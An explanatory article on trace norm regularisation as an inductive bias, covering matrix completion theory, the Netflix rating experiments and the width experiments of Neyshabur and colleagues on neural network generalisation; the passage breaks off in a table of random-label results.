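# Trace norm regularisation as an inductive bias for deep networks, and the evidence of Neyshabur and colleagues on capacity control

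## What are trace norm regularisation and inductive bias?

Trace norm regularisation is a machine learning method that favours simple solutions when the thing to learn is a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers. It adds a penalty to the training objective proportional to the matrix's trace norm, which is the sum of its singular values (roughly, the factors by which the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions). Researchers have used the method since the early 2000s for problems such as predicting film ratings from a table of users and films with most entries missing. The penalty is an example of an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learning method prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

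The trace norm came into the debate about neural networks through an analogy. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, called it a "sensible" bias for matrix problems and suggested that some similar control on norms might explain why neural networks often predict well on new examples even when they have far more parameters than training examples.

### Networks, errors and capacity

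A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2024) build these networks up from single neurons, or units. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. In most work on norms, that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights of one layer form a matrix with a row for each unit. If φ is the ReLU and we leave out the constants, a network with d weight matrices computes W_d φ(W_{d−1} φ(… φ(W_1 x))). The network's depth is d, and the number of units in a layer is the layer's width.

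If you multiply all the weights going into a ReLU unit by 10 and divide all the weights coming out of it by 10, the network computes exactly the same function. This makes it hard to measure a network by the size of its weights.

Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a loss, a number that grows with the network's mistakes on a set of labelled examples. Training error is the share of those examples that the network gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong on new ones. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. With ten equally common labels, a program that stores its training examples and guesses on everything else has zero training error and about 90% test error, so its gap is about 90 percentage points.

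In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) define the capacity of a class of models as the number of examples needed to ensure that training error and test error are close. This is roughly the largest number of examples the class can fit when the labels are random. If a class can fit only a few randomly labelled examples, a good fit by one of its models is evidence of a real pattern.

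Counting parameters is a crude way to estimate capacity, and it fails badly for large networks. Neyshabur (2017) derives a standard guarantee for a class with a finite number N of models in his doctoral thesis, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*. With probability 1−δ, every model in the class has a generalisation gap of at most √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/m), where m is the number of training examples. If a network has one million weights, each stored in 32 bits, the class has 2 to the power of 32 million members, and ln N is about 22 million. With 50,000 training examples, the formula allows a gap of about 21, which makes the guarantee useless because no error rate can exceed 1.

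Rademacher complexity is a finer measure. Take the m inputs in a sample, give each a plus or minus sign by tossing a coin, and search the class for the function f whose outputs agree best with the signs. The complexity is the average, over all coin tosses ξ, of the best agreement:

R = E[ max over f of |ξ₁f(x₁) + … + ξ_m f(x_m)| / m ]

For functions that output only +1 or −1, R lies between 0 and 1. A single fixed function on 100 inputs scores about 0.08 by chance. A class that can reproduce every pattern of signs scores 1, and any guarantee based on that score is useless.

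Large neural networks are close to this bad case, because they can fit random labels perfectly. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) concludes that the complexity of the full class should be near 1 and the bound trivial. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and argues that Rademacher complexity is the wrong tool here, since it penalises a class for everything it could fit, including what training is unlikely to produce. Neyshabur and colleagues could reply that one can choose a measure of complexity, such as a norm of the weights, and compute the capacity of only those networks that score no higher than the trained one. This reply works if the smaller class has a small capacity, which has to be shown for each norm.

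Margin is needed to make such comparisons fair. A classifier gives every label a score and picks the label with the highest one. Its margin on an example is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the others, so scores of 7 and 4 give a margin of 3. Doubling every weight in a ReLU network with three weight matrices and no bias terms multiplies all the scores by eight but leaves the predictions unchanged. The margin and the product of the three matrices' norms also grow eightfold, so dividing the norm product by the margin cancels the change.

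This correction matters because the usual training loss keeps falling as the scores grow, even after the network classifies every training example correctly, so the weights keep growing until training stops. An uncorrected norm would mostly reflect how long the training ran. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore divide by the margin, and let a small share of training examples (5% in one experiment) fall below the margin they use so that a few unusual examples do not determine the result.

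### Singular values and matrix norms

Any matrix acts on a vector in three steps: a rotation or reflection, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation or reflection. The singular values are the stretching factors, and the rank is how many of them are not zero. A low-rank matrix is simple in that few numbers are needed to specify it. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but if its rank is 2, about 4,000 numbers are enough.

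*Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (Recht, Fazel and Parrilo, 2007) sets out three norms that summarise a matrix's singular values. The trace norm, also called the nuclear norm, is their sum. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which equals the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The spectral norm is the largest singular value. For example, the diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 3 and 1 has singular values 3 and 1, so it has rank 2, trace norm 4, Frobenius norm √10 (about 3.16) and spectral norm 3.

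These three norms are all Schatten p-norms, which raise each singular value to the power p, add the results and take the p-th root of the sum. The trace norm has p = 1, the Frobenius norm has p = 2, and the spectral norm is the limit as p goes to infinity. For p below 1 the formula gives only a quasi-norm, because its value for the sum of two matrices can exceed the sum of their separate values, which cannot happen with a norm. The table compares three diagonal matrices that have the same Frobenius norm.

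| Diagonal entries | Rank | Schatten norm, p = ½ | Trace norm | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.16 and 0 | 1 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 7.46 | 4 | 3.16 | 3 |
| 2.24 and 2.24 | 2 | 8.94 | 4.47 | 3.16 | 2.24 |

These matrices all have the same Frobenius norm. The trace norm is lowest when only one singular value is nonzero and highest when the singular values are equal, and the difference is larger for the quasi-norm with p = ½. The last two matrices both have rank 2. So does a matrix with entries 3.16 and 0.001, though for most purposes it is a rank-1 matrix. Unlike rank, the trace norm changes continuously as a singular value approaches zero.

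### Explicit and implicit regularisation

Explicit regularisation adds a preference for simple solutions to the training objective. Training then minimises L(W) + λh(W), where L is the loss, h measures complexity and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The most common case is weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights (the squared Frobenius norm). If h is half that sum, its gradient is W, so a gradient step of size η multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ and also subtracts η times the gradient of the loss.

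Weight decay scales all the singular values of a matrix by one factor, while a trace norm penalty subtracts the same amount from each, as Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) explain in *Spectral Weight Decay*. Let ηλ be 0.5, far larger than anyone would use, and ignore the loss. Starting from singular values 3 and 1, weight decay gives 1.5 and 0.5, then 0.75 and 0.25. The ratio stays at three to one and the rank never drops. The trace norm penalty, applied exactly, gives 2.5 and 0.5, then 2 and 0, so the matrix has rank 1 after two steps.

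This contrast holds for penalties on a single matrix, but not when W is the product of two matrices and weight decay acts on both. In 2004, Srebro, Rennie and Jaakkola showed in *Maximum-Margin Matrix Factorization* that the smallest possible penalty on the two factors equals the trace norm of their product.

Implicit regularisation is a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the optimisation method, with no penalty in the objective. Suppose the data require only that w₁ + w₂ = 2, and gradient descent starts with both weights at zero. The gradient is always the same for the two weights, so they rise together and stop at 1 and 1. The pairs (2, 0) and (5, −3) fit just as well, but gradient descent from that start never reaches them. Of all the pairs that fit, (1, 1) has the smallest sum of squares. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) gives the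 general result that, for linear regression, gradient descent with very small steps ends at the solution nearest to its starting point.

Nobody has such a clear answer for practical networks. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that most theory describes implicit regularisation as a bias towards simpler functions, often through low norm or low rank. Much of this work studies matrix factorisation or shallow or linear networks, which differ from the networks practitioners train.

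### Why some bias is unavoidable, and what makes a good one

Data alone never settle what to predict about unseen cases. The textbook section *Limitations* on artint.info states this formally as the no-free-lunch theorem. For any training set and any two predictors A and B, A does better on unseen examples for as many of the functions consistent with the data as B does. Choosing between predictors therefore requires something besides the data. In a survey, Gordon and Desjardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples.

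Three reasonable measures of simplicity can give three different predictions from the same data. Suppose the first row of a matrix is 1 and 2, and the second row is 2 and an unknown entry x. Every value of x fits the three known entries perfectly. Minimising the rank gives x = 4, which makes the second row twice the first, while minimising the Frobenius norm gives x = 0. Minimising the trace norm gives x = 1, where the singular values are 3 and 1 and their sum is 4, compared with 5 at x = 4. Minimising the trace norm therefore does not always minimise the rank. Recht and colleagues prove that the two solutions coincide under certain conditions on the measurements, but three entries of a two-by-two matrix are too few to meet them.

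An inductive bias may be hard or soft. A hard bias rules out some solutions, as a cap on a network's width does. In Wilson's terms, a soft bias, such as a norm penalty, leaves every solution available but ranks them, so a complicated one can still be chosen if simpler ones fit the data poorly.

Neyshabur and colleagues argue that the success of an inductive bias depends on how well it captures reality relative to the capacity it allows. Their 2017 paper turns this into requirements on a complexity measure. The class of solutions that the bias favours must have small capacity, so that fitting the data is evidence of generalisation, and it must contain solutions that fit real data. A rule that always predicts the same label meets only the first requirement, and the class of all functions meets only the second. The 2014 paper adds that a computer must be able to find the favoured solution in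 reasonable time.

### From matrices to deep networks

Neyshabur and colleagues made their remark about the trace norm in a setting where one can check both tests, a network with one hidden layer and no ReLU. Such a network multiplies its two weight matrices into a single matrix W, and the width of the hidden layer only caps the rank of W. They wrote that in this setting a low trace norm ensures generalisation and also corresponds to a realistic model, with many factors that each have limited influence. The 2017 paper and Neyshabur's thesis repeat the word "sensible", both times about matrix factorisation.

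Neyshabur and colleagues cautiously suggested extending the idea to deep networks by analogy ("we suggest", "perhaps"), after experiments in which wider ReLU networks kept improving on new data. The analogy is incomplete because a network with ReLUs does not compute the product of its weight matrices, so there is no single matrix whose trace norm one could take. One can penalise the trace norm of each layer's matrix, the sum of all squared weights, or some measure that combines the layers, but these are different biases.

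The question is whether a low trace norm, or a low value of some other norm of the weights, passes both tests in a deep nonlinear network. Three claims need separate evidence: that the trace norm is a suitable bias for matrices, that norms control the capacity of deep networks, and that training finds low-norm solutions without any penalty. The trace norm could be an excellent bias for a table of film ratings even if no norm gives a useful bound on the capacity of a deep network. Gradient descent could also find low-norm solutions in every network in use, even if the low norms were not the reason for the low test error.

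## Why is the trace norm a sensible bias for matrices?

The case for the trace norm comes mostly from matrix completion problems, such as predicting missing film ratings. Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2010), in *Collaborative Filtering in a Non-Uniform World*, work with a table of Netflix ratings that has 480,189 users and 17,770 films. It holds about 100 million of 8.5 billion possible ratings, so nearly 99% of the entries are missing. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, give the usual reason for thinking the missing entries can be predicted. Only a few factors seem to shape a person's tastes, so the full table should be close to a matrix of low rank.

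### Film ratings as a linear network

Suppose each film has H numbers describing qualities such as how funny or violent it is, and each user has H numbers for how much they like those qualities. To predict a rating, we multiply each of the user's numbers by the film's matching number and add the results. If V has one row of numbers per user and U has one per film, the table of predictions is W = VUᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The learning algorithm chooses all the numbers, so the qualities need not have names.

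This is the network with one hidden layer and no ReLU that Neyshabur and colleagues used for their analogy. The input has a 1 for one film and a 0 for every other film, the values of the H hidden units are that film's numbers, and the output layer gives a predicted rating for every user. Each column of W is a combination of the H columns of V, so the rank of W cannot exceed H. With 30 hidden units, the network has about 15 million weights for a table of 8.5 billion entries.

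One way to limit such a model is to keep H small. In 2004, Srebro and colleagues proposed maximum-margin matrix factorisation, which leaves H unlimited and penalises the size of the weights instead. In its simplest version, each known entry is +1 if the user liked the film and −1 if not. Training minimises the trace norm of W plus a constant times the sum, over the known entries, of max(0, 1 − entry × prediction). An entry therefore adds nothing to the sum once its prediction has the right sign and a size of at least 1. If we hold the films' numbers fixed, each user's row is a linear classifier, and the smaller the weights that reach a margin of 1, the wider the gap between liked and disliked films. The method learns the classifiers and the films' numbers together.

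### The trace norm is the cost of the cheapest factors

The method rests on an identity that links the weights of the network to the singular values of W:

‖W‖_tr = min over all V, U with VUᵀ = W of ½(‖V‖_F² + ‖U‖_F²)

Here ‖·‖_tr is the trace norm and ‖·‖_F the Frobenius norm. In the proof, we first find factors whose penalty equals the trace norm, and then check that no factors have a smaller penalty.

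The matrix W can be written as PSQᵀ, where S is the diagonal matrix of the nonzero singular values, and P and Q each have perpendicular columns of length 1, so PᵀP and QᵀQ are identity matrices. If V = P√S and U = Q√S, then VUᵀ = PSQᵀ = W. The squared Frobenius norm of V is the sum of the diagonal entries of VᵀV = √S PᵀP √S = S, so it equals the sum of the singular values. The same holds for U, so half the sum of the two squared norms is the trace norm of W.

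Now take any factors with VUᵀ = W, and let Y = PQᵀ. Write tr for the sum of a square matrix's diagonal entries.

1. tr(YᵀW) = tr(QPᵀPSQᵀ) = tr(S), which is the trace norm of W.
2. Since W = VUᵀ, the same quantity equals tr((YU)ᵀV). This is the sum of the products of matching entries of YU and V, so it is at most ‖YU‖_F × ‖V‖_F.
3. Every singular value of Y is 0 or 1, so multiplying by Y never makes a vector longer, and ‖YU‖_F ≤ ‖U‖_F.
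4. For any two numbers a and b, ab ≤ ½(a² + b²), because (a − b)² cannot be negative.

Together these steps give ‖W‖_tr ≤ ½(‖V‖_F² + ‖U‖_F²), which completes the proof. Recht and colleagues use the same matrix Y to show that the trace norm and the spectral norm are dual.

The diagonal matrix W with entries 3 and 1 has a trace norm of 4. If both factors U and V are diagonal with entries √3 and 1, each has a squared Frobenius norm of 4, and the penalty, which is half the sum of the squared norms, is 4. If V is W and U is the identity matrix, the squared norms are 10 and 2, and the penalty is 6. The network computes the same function in both cases, but penalising the weights favours the balanced version.

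The identity holds for any number of hidden units that is at least the rank of W. One hidden unit with weights √3 and √3 contributes a singular value of 3 and a penalty of 3. Two identical units, each with weights √1.5 and √1.5, together contribute the same singular value and a penalty of 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. Widening the network beyond that rank therefore doesn't change the minimum penalty, which is why Neyshabur and colleagues could treat norm and width as separate ways of controlling a model.

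Weight decay on both layers of a linear network is therefore a trace norm penalty on the matrix that the network computes. Hastie, Mazumder and colleagues (2014), in *Matrix Completion and Low-Rank SVD via Fast Alternating Least Squares*, state that the two problems have matching solutions if the hidden layer is at least as wide as the rank of the trace norm solution. Li and Huang (2026), in *Task-Driven Kernel Flows*, extend the equivalence to an idealised network in which weight decay acts on a linear last layer and on freely adjustable features beneath it. The proof above assumes a penalty and a network that computes VUᵀ, so gradient descent without a penalty and networks with ReLUs require separate arguments.

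### Why the penalty lowers the rank

Suppose we know a matrix Y completely, though with some noise, and look for a simpler matrix X close to it by minimising

½‖X − Y‖_F² + τ‖X‖_tr

Cai, Candès and Shen (2008) prove in *A Singular Value Thresholding Algorithm for Matrix Completion* that the solution keeps the singular vectors of Y and lowers each singular value by τ, stopping at zero. This is called soft-thresholding. With τ = 0.5, singular values of 3, 1 and 0.2 become 2.5, 0.5 and 0.

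The matrix problem splits into one small problem for each singular value. Hastie and colleagues show this with a known inequality, by which the Frobenius distance between two matrices is at least the distance between their lists of singular values. The distances are equal when the matrices share their singular vectors, so we can give X the singular vectors of Y. For each singular value s of Y, we then need the x ≥ 0 that minimises ½(x − s)² + τx, which has slope x − s + τ. If s is larger than τ, the minimum is at x = s − τ, where the slope is zero. Otherwise, the slope is positive for every x above zero, so the minimum is at x = 0.

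If the penalty is instead half the squared Frobenius norm, at the same strength, the expression becomes ½(x − s)² + ½τx², which is smallest at x = s/(1 + τ). As with weight decay on a single matrix, this only rescales the singular values, here to 2, 0.67 and 0.13. The gradient of this penalty is τx, which shrinks to zero as x does, whereas the gradient of the trace norm penalty is τ for any positive x, however small.

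The constant pull also shrinks the singular values that represent real structure, from 3 to 2.5 in the example. Hastie and colleagues mention that one can correct for this afterwards by adding the penalty strength back to each remaining singular value.

When entries are missing, an algorithm can repeat the thresholding. The *softImpute* method that Hastie and colleagues describe fills the gaps with its current predictions, subtracts the penalty strength from each singular value of the completed table, and uses the result as its next predictions. Cai and colleagues ran a related algorithm on 30,000 by 30,000 matrices in 17 minutes on a desktop computer. The *Matrix Completion Survey* (2025) still presents this algorithm as a standard method.

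### Why a computer can find the solution

Candès and Recht note that every known exact algorithm for finding the lowest-rank matrix that fits a set of entries takes time doubly exponential in the size of the matrix. The trace norm avoids this difficulty because it is convex, meaning that the trace norm of the average of two matrices is never more than the average of their trace norms. Rank is not convex. The diagonal matrices with entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have rank 1, but their average, with entries (½, ½), has rank 2. All three have a trace norm of 1. When the loss is also convex, as squared error is, any local minimum of the regularised loss is a global one, so a search that only moves downhill cannot get stuck at a poor solution.

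The problem is convex, but general-purpose solvers for such problems could handle only about a hundred users and a hundred items, according to Rennie and Srebro in *Fast Maximum Margin Matrix Factorization for Collaborative Prediction*, so they ran gradient descent on U and V instead. That problem is not convex, since changing the sign of both factors gives an equally good solution while the average of the two solutions is zero. But Salakhutdinov and Srebro cite a theorem that every local minimum is still a global one if the number of hidden units exceeds the smaller side of the table. For Netflix that would require more than 17,770 units. They used 30 or 100 to save computation, so the theorem does not cover their experiments.

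### How many entries are enough

A norm is useful as a bias only if low-norm matrices cannot fit everything. Srebro and Shraibman (2005), in *Rank, Trace-Norm and Max-Norm*, test this with Rademacher complexity. Their argument is simplest for an n × n table of which we observe s entries at random positions. We put a random sign at each observed position and a zero everywhere else, then ask how well a matrix with trace norm at most A can match the signs.

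Every matrix with trace norm at most A is a weighted average of rank-one matrices with trace norm at most A. An average cannot match the random signs better than its best member does, so only rank-one matrices need checking. Their highest total agreement with the signs is A times the largest singular value of the matrix of signs. If the s observations are spread evenly across the table, each of the n rows has about s/n of them, and the largest singular value is about √(s/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Dividing the total agreement by s gives a complexity of about A/√(sn).

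A matrix of rank r whose entries have typical size 1 has a trace norm of at most n√r. Setting A = n√r gives a complexity of about √(rn/s), which is small once the number of observations s is well above rn, roughly the count of numbers needed to specify a rank-r matrix.

Foygel and Srebro (2011), in *Concentration-Based Guarantees for Low-Rank Matrix Reconstruction*, give a sharper version for n by m tables, with n the longer side. Among matrices with trace norm at most √(rnm), choose the one with the smallest total absolute error on the observed entries. Its average absolute error over the whole table is then, in expectation, at most ε worse than that of any rank-r matrix with entries of typical size 1, provided that the number of observations is at least of the order of

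r(n + m) log(n) / ε²

The noise can be of any kind, but the observed positions must be a uniformly random sample. For a table the size of Netflix's with r = 10 and ε = 0.5, the formula gives 260 million observations before including the unspecified constant, but only 100 million exist. The theorem is therefore more useful for describing how the need for data grows than for guaranteeing the accuracy of a particular model.

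The stronger reason for calling the trace norm a sensible bias is that the same bound holds with the squared trace norm divided by nm in place of r. Suppose each singular value of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix is half the one before. The matrix has rank 1,000, but if its entries have a typical size of 1, its squared trace norm divided by nm is only 3, so it is about as easy to learn as a matrix of rank 3. Neyshabur and colleagues had such cases in mind when they described a realistic model as one with many factors of limited influence. A cap on the rank would remove most of those factors.

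The trace norm is a less reliable substitute for rank when only the signs of the entries matter. Foygel and Srebro cite earlier results showing that a low-rank matrix can reproduce a table of signs, but that reproducing it with a margin of 1 may require an exponentially larger trace norm.

Under stricter conditions, minimising the trace norm recovers the missing entries exactly. Candès and Recht proved that for most n by n matrices of low rank r, about n^1.2 × r × log n randomly chosen entries are enough. *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (2009) reduced the power of n to 1, but with more logarithms and stronger conditions. *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion* (Recht, 2009) then gave a short proof that a constant times r(n₁ + n₂)log²(2n₂) entries suffice for an n₁ by n₂ matrix with n₂ ≥ n₁. Since a rank-r matrix has r(n₁ + n₂ − r) free parameters, hardly any method could need far fewer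 entries.

These theorems assume incoherence, which means that the matrix's singular vectors are spread across many rows and columns. This excludes matrices whose content is concentrated in a few entries. For example, if a table has a 1 in one corner and zeros elsewhere, someone who sees a random 90% of its entries has a 10% chance of seeing only zeros, and then no method can tell where the 1 is.

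In practice, matrices can be recovered from far fewer observations than the constants in the proofs suggest. Cai and colleagues recovered matrices of rank about 10 with nearly a billion entries from 0.4% of those entries, or around six observations per free parameter. Recht's formula has a leading constant of 32, and for a matrix of that size it gives at least 2.3 billion observations, more than the matrix has entries.

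### Evidence from film ratings

In a small first test, Srebro and colleagues took the 100 users and 100 films with the most ratings in the MovieLens dataset and split the ratings into four parts, using each part in turn as the test set. Their method predicted the wrong number of stars 54.8% of the time on average, against 55.8% for the better of two older methods, and its average error was 0.673 stars against 0.687. For each test set and each error measure, they picked the version of their method that did best in cross-validation. Seven of the eight versions they picked used the max-norm, a relative of the trace norm that limits the weights of every user and film separately, whereas the trace norm limits them on average. So the experiment supports low-norm factors in general more than the trace norm in particular.

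Larger tests were more favourable. Rennie and Srebro compared maximum-margin factorisation with Benjamin Marlin's published results for nine other methods and reported that it substantially outperformed them all.

### What goes wrong when entries are observed unevenly

The trace norm guarantee depends on uniform sampling, as Srebro and Shraibman showed in 2005, but real ratings are not sampled uniformly. Some Netflix users rated more than 10,000 films and others fewer than five. If all the observations come from a block with n^(2/3) rows and columns, a matrix with a trace norm below 3n can reproduce any pattern of signs in the block. The block has n^(4/3) entries, which is 100 million for n = 1 million. Guarantees based on rank or on the max-norm hold for any sampling pattern.

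Salakhutdinov and Srebro showed that this can cause a failure that no setting of the penalty can fix. In a simulation, they drew half of 140,000 observations from a block with 300 rows and columns and half from a separate block with 4,700. The true matrix had rank 2, and each observation had random noise about the same size as the signal.

A row in the small block has about 233 observations, so its noise has length about 15. A row in the large block has about 15 observations and noise of length about 4. The noise in the small block therefore has larger singular values, and a penalty strong enough to remove them also removes real structure from the large block. A weaker penalty that suits the large block lets the model fit noise in the small one.

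Their remedy is the weighted trace norm, which is the trace norm of the matrix after each row and column has been multiplied by the square root of the probability that an observation falls in it. In the simulation, the plain trace norm of the true matrix is about 424 in the small block and 6,650 in the large one. The weighted trace norm is about 0.71 in both, so one penalty strength can work for the whole table. Weighting reduced the lowest error above the noise from 0.498 to 0.430, where always predicting zero would score about 1.

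They also tested a partial weighting on Netflix's data by raising the probabilities to a power α, where α = 0 gives the plain trace norm and α = 1 gives the full weighting. The table gives the root mean squared error in stars on Netflix's own evaluation set, where the company's system scored 0.9514.

| α | 30 hidden units | 100 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain) | 0.9235 | 0.9203 |
| 0.5 | 0.9159 | 0.9127 |
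| 0.75 | 0.9128 | 0.9098 |
| 0.9 | 0.9091 | 0.9062 |
| 1 (full) | 0.9105 | 0.9071 |

The plain trace norm beat Netflix's system, and weighting it increased the gain by almost half. These models also cap the rank, so they do not test the trace norm alone. But the wider model did better at every α, which fits the idea that a norm penalty keeps extra hidden units from causing overfitting.

The weighting penalises users more strongly the more ratings they have given. Salakhutdinov and Srebro call this unorthodox, because a prior preference normally matters less as data accumulate. Many competitors were already using it by accident, probably because of a mistake in a gradient calculation. A year later, *Learning with the Weighted Trace-norm under Arbitrary Sampling Distributions* (2011) gave a theoretical justification by proving learning guarantees for the weighted norm. It also found signs that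 weights estimated from the observed entries may work better than the true probabilities.

Recommender systems now rely more on clicks and views than on star ratings. The table then has a 1 where a user has interacted with an item and a 0 everywhere else, and practitioners often give the 1s more weight in the loss. This weighting changes the loss rather than the penalty. Ayoub, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Weighting Improve Matrix Factorization for Recommender Systems?*, found that large models usually do as well or better without the weighting, while small models can benefit from it.

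Ayoub and colleagues also report a result that counts against the trace norm. Some of these models learn a matrix of similarities between items as a product of two factors, so weight decay on the factors is a trace norm penalty on the similarity matrix. Their co-author Harald Steck had earlier compared this with penalising the squared Frobenius norm of the product itself, on unweighted data, and the Frobenius penalty did better by a fairly sizable margin. So even for linear models, whether the trace norm is the better bias depends on the matrix being learned.

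## What did Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro find when they widened networks?

In the film-rating models, extra hidden units did no harm as long as a penalty kept the weights small. In 2014 Neyshabur and colleagues reported that the test error of ReLU networks kept falling as they added hidden units, even though they trained the networks without any penalty. This led them to suggest that deep networks have an implicit bias comparable to the trace norm.

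### The width experiments

Neyshabur and colleagues used two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles), each with ten classes. They shrank every image to 100 pixels and trained on 50,000 images from MNIST or 40,000 from CIFAR-10. Each network had one hidden layer of ReLUs, and they varied the number of units in it. Each hidden unit has 100 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, so a network with H hidden units has 110H weights.

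They trained with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step (100 here), and with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. They used no weight decay or other explicit regularisation. The usual loss approaches zero without ever reaching it, so they altered it to make an example's loss exactly zero once the correct label's score is at least 13 above every other score. They could then train until the loss on the whole training set was zero. Networks that reach this point all fit the training data equally well, so differences in their test error must come from which perfect fit each one reached.

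On MNIST, 32 units (3,520 weights) were enough for zero training error, but test error kept falling as the network grew wider. It did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training images, which happens from 455 units. The textbook expectation is that test error first falls with width, because a wider network can represent the true pattern better, and then rises, because a very wide network can also fit accidents of the sample. Guarantees based on counting parameters get about ten times weaker when the number of weights grows a hundredfold, so they worsen with width even as test error improves.

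Wider networks might still have done better only because they could represent the true pattern better. To rule this out, Neyshabur and colleagues relabelled the data so that a tiny network could represent the pattern exactly. They trained a network with 4 hidden units on all the MNIST images, including the test images, and then replaced the labels with its predictions. For CIFAR-10 they used 16 units. Any network at least this wide can represent the new labels without error, so extra units no longer help in that way. They then trained networks of many widths on 2,000 of the relabelled images and averaged the results over five repetitions. As width increased, test error kept falling even after training error had reached zero.

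They then changed 5% of the new labels at random, to see whether wide networks would fit the noise and do worse on new images. They found no significant overfitting, and wider networks still did better.

With the original labels and 2,000 training images, they also tried weight decay, choosing its strength on separate validation images. Weight decay lowered test error slightly, and extra width still helped. The gain may have been small because training already ended at solutions with small weights, or because the sum of squared weights is not the quantity that matters.

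Finally, they replaced stochastic gradient descent with batch conjugate gradient descent, which computes each gradient from all the training examples. The results were almost identical, so the randomness of small batches does not explain why wide networks avoid overfitting.

### Why a small network that fits is not enough

Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that something other than network size limits capacity in these experiments. They used a theorem about what algorithms can learn to answer the possible objection that learning works because the images are simple enough for a small network to label.

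Suppose some network with D inputs and H hidden ReLUs labels every example correctly. Under an assumption from cryptography, no algorithm whose data and computing time grow only polynomially with D and H can guarantee even a 50% chance of finding a predictor with error below 25%. This holds even if H grows as slowly as log D. It holds for any kind of predictor the algorithm returns, so training a much larger network does not remove this limit.

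The proof shows that small networks can express a problem already believed to be hard. Each input is a list of D numbers, all +1 or −1. A rule is a list w of D weights, also +1 or −1, and an input x satisfies the rule if the sum w·x of matching products is positive. The label is positive only if x satisfies all of k rules. Two ReLUs are enough to check one rule:

max(w·x, 0) − max(w·x − 1, 0)

Because w·x is a whole number, this equals 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it doesn't. For w·x = 3 it gives 3 − 2 = 1, and for w·x = −2 it gives 0 − 0 = 0. The sum over all the rules is k if every rule holds and at most k − 1 otherwise, so a threshold between k − 1 and k gives the right label. A network with 2k hidden units can therefore express the problem. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz had shown in 2014 that no efficient algorithm can learn it if k grows with D, however slowly.

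The theorem concerns the worst case, which real images evidently are not. A small network can label them, but they must also have some other helpful property. Neyshabur and colleagues proposed that this property might be that a network with a low norm can label them.

In their proof, the hidden units' weights are all 1 or −1, and the squares of all the network's weights add up to only a little over 2kD. So the theorem also rules out an efficient algorithm that succeeds whenever a network with such a low norm fits the labels. A low norm could still explain why a trained network predicts well, but it cannot by itself explain why training finds a good solution quickly.

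### The analogy with matrix factorisation

Neyshabur and colleagues took the idea of a norm from the same network without ReLUs, where they preferred a low trace norm to a cap on width. They suggested that ReLU networks might also succeed because the data can be represented well with a small overall norm, and the optimisation method finds such a representation without a penalty on the norm.

The analogy explains why extra width could lower the test error. A network with 64 units can copy a network with 32 and set the weights of its other 32 units to zero. The lowest norm needed to fit the training data therefore cannot rise with width, and it may fall because the wider network has more ways to fit the data.

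Neyshabur and colleagues therefore proposed thinking of the ideal model as an infinitely wide network limited only by its norm. A network of ordinary width approximates this ideal, and its width is chosen for computational reasons, as in the film-rating models. The 2014 paper also contains a theorem on what weight decay penalises in such an infinite network.

The film-rating models had an explicit penalty on the weights, but the ReLU networks had none, so the analogy relied on gradient descent finding low-norm solutions on its own. There was little evidence for this at the time. In his 2017 thesis, Neyshabur cited new evidence that gradient descent does this for matrix factorisation if the weights start close to zero and the steps are small.

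Neyshabur and colleagues did not measure any norm in these experiments. They wrote that they did not know what the hidden measure of complexity was, and offered "perhaps norm" as a guess. The width results fit any measure that does not rise as networks get wider.

They were more confident that the optimisation method was responsible. They reasoned that the vast majority of perfect fits for a large network "would horribly overfit", so training must be reaching unusual ones. Networks that overfit this way do exist, and one can be made by training on the real training set together with wrongly labelled test images. But Neyshabur and colleagues did not measure how common such solutions are, and their result with conjugate gradient descent is equally consistent with good solutions being so common that most methods find one.

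In a later survey, *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), Neyshabur, Tomioka and colleagues wrote that different optimisation methods should bring different implicit regularisation. They designed a method whose steps do not depend on how the weights of a ReLU unit are scaled, and it beat stochastic gradient descent on several benchmarks. This shows that the optimisation method can affect test error, but not that it is the main reason wide networks avoid overfitting.

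### Networks that fit random labels

The 2014 experiments randomised only 5% of the labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues randomised all of them, and credited Neyshabur and colleagues with raising the question of what limits a network's capacity, if not its size. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) also treats the puzzle as an old one that the 2016 experiment sharpened.

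Zhang and colleagues trained several networks on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, first with the true labels and then with random ones, without changing the training settings. The table shows the results with no weight decay and no random cropping of the images. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
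|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
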